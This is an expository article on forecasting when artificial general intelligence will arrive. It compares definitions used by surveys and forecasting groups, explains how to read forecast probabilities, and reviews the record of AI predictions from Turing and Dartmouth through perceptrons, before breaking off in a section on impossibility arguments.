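# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive: feasibility, cost and the record of past predictions

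## What an AGI forecast predicts and what it is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Today's forecasts come from AI companies, surveys of academics, forecasting panels, prediction markets and mathematical models. The predicted dates range from the next few years to well into the twenty-second century.

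Part of that spread comes from differing definitions of "AGI". The definition in OpenAI's charter covers "most economically valuable work", others cover every task, and some exclude physical labor. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that differing definitions account for some of the disagreement, but that much of it remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

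### Four questions behind one date

A date for AGI may answer any of these:

1. Can known methods produce AGI at all, and if so, when?
2. When could someone afford to build it?
3. When will it be cheap enough to use in place of people?
4. When will it be in wide use?

The answers can be years apart. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do all of a professional's job, but it costs $600 to do what the professional does in an hour for $100. AGI then exists by any definition based only on ability, yet few employers have a reason to switch. If the system's cost falls to $90, they have a reason, but they still need to reorganize their work, satisfy regulators and find enough computers.

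That last delay can be long. Sarma and colleagues at RAND cite research showing that when American factories electrified, productivity gains trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Their scheme has no separate stage for the cost of running the system, although several of the best-known forecasts differ on that cost.

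### Methods and computation

"Known methods" has meant different things at different times. In symbolic AI, programmers write facts and rules of inference in symbols, and the program derives conclusions from them. Connectionist AI uses a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections, and learns by adjusting the weights to improve the network's outputs. Both traditions go back to the 1950s. Today's large language models are connectionist, so current arguments about feasibility are mostly about what such networks can learn.

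The cost of building and running AI systems depends largely on compute, or computing resources. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, but writers often confuse them because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, running continuously for 100 days, carry out about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters usually count compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

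A developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over millions of users. The price of that training determines who can afford to build AGI. Running the trained model, called inference, costs money for every additional hour of work, so AGI can compete with a salary only if inference is cheap enough.

Raw compute understates progress because better algorithms get the same result from less calculation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. If a new algorithm reaches a given level of ability with a quarter of the calculation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP that uses it counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, noted in August 2026 that this correction depends on the chosen measure of capability, because nobody can say that two models are equally capable without one.

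### The main targets

The most cited survey dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. It says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people who work at it. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations, and arrives when someone could build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and the instructions for both include "think feasibility, not adoption". The respondents' median dates for the two were about seventy years apart, even though the definitions sound nearly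 identical.

HLMI has had other meanings. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, with no mention of cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) introduced the "better and more cheaply" wording in its report on the first AI Impacts survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which one group of respondents got the AI Impacts wording and the other got a definition of "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach that level when they can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition leaves out cost and allows machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks.

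Secondary accounts often blur these differences. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives the AI Impacts threshold as "better or more cheaply", which is much easier to meet than the actual threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although its wording expressly excludes that requirement.

Transformative AI is a target of another sort, because the test is what the technology does to the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that left much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

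- AI does all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- AI performs, unaided, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

Only the route through jobs includes cost. AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so a forecaster may give an earlier date for transformative AI than for AGI.

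A more recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Its inference must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same article instead describes the threshold as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

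For the $100-an-hour professional, the panel's cap is $500 an hour. A system that costs $400 an hour passes the panel's test but fails the AI Impacts test. If the price of running a system halved every year, it would take a little over two years to fall from $500 to $100, so the difference in cost limits alone can lead forecasters to different dates.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pools its users' predictions, defines AGI by four conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, they require general robotic abilities but not the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights. A system that can do most remote office work could therefore fall short of the definition because it lacks robotic abilities, and a system that meets the definition could still be unable to do most remote jobs.

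The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. For a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the comparison also covers choosing and interpreting experiments, and the company would prefer the AI to a staff of human researchers who are all as good as the very best and work without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work, and is what the group means when it does write "AGI".

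These milestones limit how much compute the AI may use, whereas the surveys use wage comparisons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) limits the Automated Coder to 5% of the company's compute and the researcher to 1%. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, 5% is $500 million, regardless of what its programmers earn. TED-AI has a looser limit. It may use half of the country's AI compute, and although it must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, it only has to handle any tenth of them at one time.

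| Target | Limit on cost | What a date for it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Cheaper than human workers at every task | When AI is cheap enough to replace people |
| FAOL | Cheaper than human workers in every occupation | When AI is cheap enough to replace people |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | None | When AI has the ability |
| Transformative AI, rough definition | None | When AI has changed the world |
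| Transformative AI, route through jobs | About the cost of employing people | When AI is cheap enough to replace people |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | Five times the cost of equivalent human labor | When capable AI is on sale at a tolerable price |
| AC | 5% of the company's compute | When an AI company could do without human coders |
| SAR | 1% of the company's compute, plus the coder's 5% | When an AI company could do without human researchers |
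| TED-AI | Half of US AI compute for any tenth of remote jobs | When AI has the ability, at a price someone can pay |

### How to read the probabilities

A full forecast is a curve, F(t), that gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. The quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%, so the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will happen between them.

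Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on such a curve. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The others saw fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long right-hand tail, to each person's three points, and averaged the n curves year by year:

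F_average(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The survey's median is the year in which this average crosses 50%, which may differ from the year a typical respondent would name. Fitting gamma curves also assumes that the event will happen eventually, because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%. A respondent who suspects that it never will can be represented only by a curve with a very long tail.

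Most AGI forecasts are lopsided, with a long tail of later dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart. In a distribution of this shape, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median.

Newspapers confused the mode of a forecast with its median when they covered *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was the lead author's modal year, that his median was already 2028, and that other members of the team had later medians. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central date and reported the gap as a delay. The AI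 Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected to the comparison. It also distinguished the median of a model's many simulated runs from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, since the two can differ considerably.

Conditions matter as much as the choice of average. The LEAP experts gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100. Their median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, applies only if it does. To remove the condition, multiply:

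P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, if it comes before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. The calculation is rough, because it treats the medians of two separate questions as one person's beliefs, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel forecast.

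The question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, and agreement could come earlier or later than AGI itself. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal raised this problem with an earlier question, for which a report had presented predictions about the panel's opinion as probabilities of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report.

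Other forecasts assume that nobody slows the technology down. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its January article had described its forecasters' overall forecasts as predictions of what would happen in the world, but the group later acknowledged that some forecasters had been assuming no slowdown all along. Anyone who thinks regulation, war or a deliberate pause is likely has reason to expect later dates than these. The AI Impacts survey makes a milder assumption, that science continues "without major negative disruption", in its HLMI question but not in its FAOL question.

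### Where the dates come from

Forecasters use several kinds of evidence, and each suits some of the four questions better than others. Case histories of earlier predictions show which kinds of reasoning misled capable people. Theoretical arguments address whether current methods can reach AGI, but they rarely give a year for its arrival. Measurements of resources such as chips, electricity and investment, and of the brain's processing rate, help show who could afford to build and run AGI.

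Trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity into the future, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It produces precise dates, but the forecaster must first decide what value counts as AGI. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear what task length corresponds to its Automated Coder. Surveys collect the judgment of people who know the technology well. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that most respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting.

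Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened. No forecasts of AGI itself have resolved yet, as Sarma and colleagues observe, so existing track records come from smaller questions, such as when a model would reach a given mark on a test or how fast spending on compute would grow.

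## Predictions from the symbolic and early neural-network decades

Between 1950 and 1970, several founders of AI research published dates by which they expected machines to match or surpass human thinking. Nearly all of those dates had passed by 2000 without any such machine. None of the forecasters used the term AGI, and each had a different threshold in mind, so it is fairest to judge each forecast by its own threshold.

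### Turing's fifty years

Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years people could program a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. That standard is far below AGI. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for that.

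He based the figure for storage on the brain. Estimates of its capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end and thought that most of it held visual impressions. He saw no need for faster machines, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The hard part was the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

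60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

That is just enough to fill the computer's memory, provided that none of the work is discarded. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it.

By 2000 an ordinary home computer's disk held many times the predicted 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), but no program met Turing's standard until about twenty-five years later. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona they picked it 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which is still within Turing's 70% limit. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the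 1960s, fooled them 23% of the time, which was too rarely to meet the standard.

Another model in the study, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. The model needs roughly two operations per weight for each word or part of a word it produces. A computer that does a thousand operations a second, about the pace of machines in 1950, would take about 25 years to produce one. Turing was therefore badly wrong about speed, at least for the method that eventually worked, but he was right that teaching a machine would be more practical than writing out everything it had to know.

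### The Dartmouth proposal and the ten-year predictions

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a plan for a summer workshop. The organizers conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The topics included language, abstract concepts, problems that only people could then solve, and machines that improve themselves. The organizers thought that ten carefully chosen people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months. They accepted that computers might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

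Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal as a reader in 1955 would have. They found it careful and well organized, and its four organizers were as expert as anyone could be in a field that hardly existed. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, a computer with 73,728 bits of memory. Expecting AI from such machines meant assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing, which was not obviously right or wrong. Yet every task the proposal listed turned out to be much harder than the organizers expected.

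Herbert Simon and Allen Newell went further and set deadlines. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. In an address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. The address was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

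| Prediction for November 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A digital computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Missed by thirty years: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Missed: a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and AI systems have since proved far more important results |
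| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score: computers were already composing in 1957, but nobody had said which critics would decide |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Missed as worded, although computer models did change how many psychologists thought |

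Simon and Newell also said that the range of problems machines could handle would, "in a visible future", match the range to which people had applied their minds. This prediction is close to one of AGI, but it has no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of their reasoning. They argued that researchers were working out how people solve ill-structured problems, which have vague goals and no known procedure, and that any large, fast computer could follow the same rules of thumb. Their evidence was a handful of programs. One told the letter O from the letter A, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and another designed small electric motors. They warned that successful examples were "still very few".

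The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recounted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958 and wrote that achieving the problem-solving power they had predicted would require only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves.

Simon never gave up the predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a reference, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That verdict is defensible on the direction of research but wrong about the dates, since chess took forty years instead of ten.

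In a better-known prediction, Simon said that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service.

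The context softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, and it can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a clerk and twice as productive as a gardener, then while machines are scarce, more gets done with machines in the office and people in the garden. Simon's sentence about capability is separate from this economic argument. It covers all work, including physical work, and it was wrong in both 1980 and 1985.

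### Good and Minsky

In 1959, according to Muehlhauser, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He thought a good enough machine would cost perhaps $100 million. Once it existed, people could have it design a better one, and machines would soon take over all problems of science and technology.

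By 1962, Good's predicted date was 1978, and his cost estimate was 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the mind of a baby to cost many times more, and a baby Newton to cost only a little more than that. He had no lizard-level machine from which to measure these increases.

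In his best-known forecast, from 1965, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is a higher bar than AGI. In 1970 he estimated that it would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither forecast came true, though Good expressed uncertainty in both.

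Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organizers, said in a 1961 discussion that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s. Minsky gave no estimate of the computing power it would take. In the 1961 discussion he had said that an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

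The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot at the center of the article. He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky's later claim that he had been a cautious realist at the time has weaker support, because the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for it dates from 1981.

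### The sceptics

Some of the founders' colleagues disagreed at the time. Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory and a Dartmouth organizer, said in 1961 that a computer can imitate a process only if someone can describe it exactly, and that nobody could do this for the brain. He suspected that recognizing patterns and translating languages would require a different kind of machine, in which each function was spread over many components. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". John Pierce, Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's optimism about the 704 by asking, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

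Dreyfus made the most detailed case in a paper for the RAND Corporation. He described how game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each gone through quick success on simple tasks, then lofty claims, then unexpected difficulty. Some shorter-term forecasts had already failed. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device within two years that could read a whole page at a glance. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and learned mainly that syntax and meaning were more complicated than anyone had thought.

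Dreyfus explained these failures by comparing how people and programs play chess. A human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then "counts out" moves and replies one by one, whereas programs could only count out. In the same way, people use context to discard most meanings of an ambiguous sentence without listing them, and see at once which features of a problem are essential. Dreyfus concluded that programmers could not reduce these abilities to explicit steps, and that progress would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, modeled on the brain.

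Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program played even amateur chess, but an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was mostly right, however, about the limits of hand-written rules in language and perception. Computers later gained the abilities he thought beyond programming through learning, and they did so on the digital hardware he had advised researchers to abandon. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions by recognizing patterns, and that neural networks had overtaken people in every one of Dreyfus's areas except problem solving.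 Since then AI has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Muehlhauser admires Dreyfus's paper, as do Armstrong and colleagues, but they all think he overstated his case. Armstrong and colleagues add that a sensible reader in 1965 had every reason to ignore the paper, because an outsider was contradicting the experts in an insulting tone. The Dartmouth group had better credentials, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth. Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He might well have shared the optimists' hopes after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that nobody can set hindsight aside completely.

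The other famous attack came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an outside opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill found respectable, if disappointing, results in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger.

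If each step offers b choices, a search d steps deep has b^d paths to examine. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so ten moves, five by each side, give

35^10 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 sequences

A chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves further ahead means examining about 35^2, or 1,225, times as many positions. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore look only about two moves further ahead, and faster hardware does little for a program that searches blindly. Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had given them a lot of knowledge about one subject, which counted against any general method.

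The combinatorial explosion remains a problem, and no later system has overcome it by searching every possibility. Successful programs search selectively, and many learn from examples which paths to explore. Lighthill mistakenly treated the difficult tasks of his day as lasting barriers. He called recognizing handwriting "completely out of reach", dismissed the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech as "wholly wasted", and saw poor prospects for commercial translation. All three are now routine. Large language models also weaken his claim that general methods fail. They depend on human knowledge, as he said they must, but they learn it from text, so nobody has to program it in subject by subject.

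According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the brain models would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between, which they did not do. John McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth workshop with Minsky, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The survey nevertheless destroyed the British academic establishment's confidence in AI for almost a decade.

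### Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

Investors came back in the early 1980s to fund expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Sales of AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about such products and that few people expected general intelligence soon.

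In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers using parallel machines that ran programs written in formal logic. The planners assumed that more logical inferences per second would bring machines closer to conversation, translation and expert reasoning. The government spent roughly $400 million. By 1992 the engineers had working parallel machines, but the machines lacked the general abilities the planners had expected, and cheaper mass-produced computers were overtaking the special hardware.

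Douglas Lenat thought common sense was what AI lacked. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday facts that people take for granted, for example that someone who has died cannot buy a house. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. This forecast was unusually testable because it broke the problem into units of work. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, after more than a thousand person-years. Those counts are not strictly comparable with Lenat's, since many of the entries are simple facts, but his estimate was still far too low. Cyc found some commercial uses but never reached Lenat's goal of knowing enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

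### Perceptrons and backpropagation

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described symbolic AI, which was built on problem solving and logic, as a rival to connectionist AI, which was built on learning and statistics. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was the first connectionist celebrity. His perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, it adjusts its weights to move the total towards the correct side of the threshold.

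The Navy, which funded Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, demonstrated it to reporters in July 1958. After fifty attempts, a simulation on an IBM 704 had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported that a first machine able to read and write would take about a year and cost $100,000. The demonstration provided no evidence about walking or consciousness, and neither the Navy nor the newspaper gave a date for those. The machine that Rosenblatt's group built learned to classify simple shapes and letters.

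In 1969 Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved what such networks cannot learn. The simplest case is "exclusive or": the answer should be yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, the weights w1 and w2, and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs off, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- First input on, answer yes: w1 > t
- Second input on, answer yes: w2 > t
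- Both inputs on, answer no: w1 + w2 ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no choice of weights meets all the conditions, however long the perceptron trains.

Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and a third can turn on when the first is on and the second is off. The difficulty was training the intermediate units, because the training examples don't specify their correct outputs. Minsky and Papert admitted that their theorems did not settle the matter for networks with more layers, but gave an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to such networks was sterile. Funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing.

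Their intuition turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers from the error in its output, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed, and then adjusts them all. Several people had found versions of it earlier, but it became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature*. They showed that a network could learn to detect symmetry and fill in relationships in two small family trees. They predicted no date for human-level AI, and warned that the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

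Other advocates of the revival also rarely predicted dates. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three were based on trends in computer power. None of the forecasters in the collection foresaw how much backpropagation would gain from scale. It transformed image recognition only around 2012, when researchers had far larger data sets and much faster chips.

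### Did the whole field promise AGI in twenty years?

People often joke that AI has been twenty years away since it began. Good and Simon did predict it in twenty years, and Minsky predicted it within a generation, which is not much longer. In 1972, Lighthill received letters from scientists who still saw the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000.

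Most of their colleagues expected a longer wait. The first known survey, from 1972, reached 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and Donald Michie of Edinburgh published it the following year. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Only the last and largest group, which put the date after 2022, was not wrong. The sample was small, and the respondents apparently did not say how sure they were, but the survey is better evidence of what ordinary researchers expected than a few famous quotations.

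Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and many wanted to avoid repeating their elders' mistakes. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977, McCarthy's estimate was "five to 500 years". AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior figures warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

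This evidence has gaps. Muehlhauser describes his study as unsystematic, and he found no further survey before 2005. He came across forecasts that the collection had missed, and about 70% of its 65 individual forecasts come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one series of interviews. Sceptics may also have had less reason to publish a date. Armstrong and colleagues found that published predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, but this finding covers only people who publish dates. The joke fits a few prominent optimists before about 1973, but not the field as a whole.

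### How each tradition went wrong

Symbolic researchers judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. Computers in the 1950s did calculations that had demanded rare skill, so it seemed natural that they would soon do what any child can. Armstrong and colleagues think this helps to explain the confidence at Dartmouth, where nobody had reason to suspect that parsing English was harder than advanced mathematics. Chess misled people in the same way. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that early researchers expected the secret of great chess to reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue eventually played great chess but could do nothing else.

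Symbolic researchers also generalized from their success on toy problems, a kind of progress Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree to reach the moon. A program that stacks blocks on an imaginary table deals with few objects, and its programmer has already decided which facts matter. In a larger world the possibilities multiply, and somebody has to choose the relevant facts again. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, wrote that the field's pioneers quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but the few problems left were the hard ones.

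A third mistake was to assume that people can write down what they know. Concepts such as "abstraction" looked simpler than they were because they had ordinary names, and a formal model of part of a concept looked like the beginning of a model of the whole. Lenat's estimate depended on the same belief, because a count of rules is useful only if common sense consists mostly of rules.

Connectionists made a different mistake by arguing from resemblance. The perceptron looked loosely like a group of nerve cells, and once it had learned to tell left from right, its Navy sponsors predicted that its successors would do everything a nervous system does. Shannon noted in 1963 that simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, compared with the ten billion he attributed to the brain (the actual number is about 86 billion), and that nobody would know how to connect so many. Minsky and Papert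 made the opposite error when they guessed that deeper networks would share the limits of shallow ones. Both the Navy's prediction and theirs were based on networks far too small to show what large ones could learn.

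## Arguments about whether current methods can reach AGI

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that today's methods, or close variants, can produce it. The leading systems are large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then improve with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. Some critics argue that no method of learning from data could reach human-like intelligence in practice. Others, like Dreyfus in 1965, think the machines of their day lack some particular ability.

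### A claimed proof of impossibility

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it is solvable in principle but the work grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on human behavior and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

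Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviors, people might respond to s with any in a smaller set, B_s. The engineer draws examples of situations and behaviors from a distribution D, and must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

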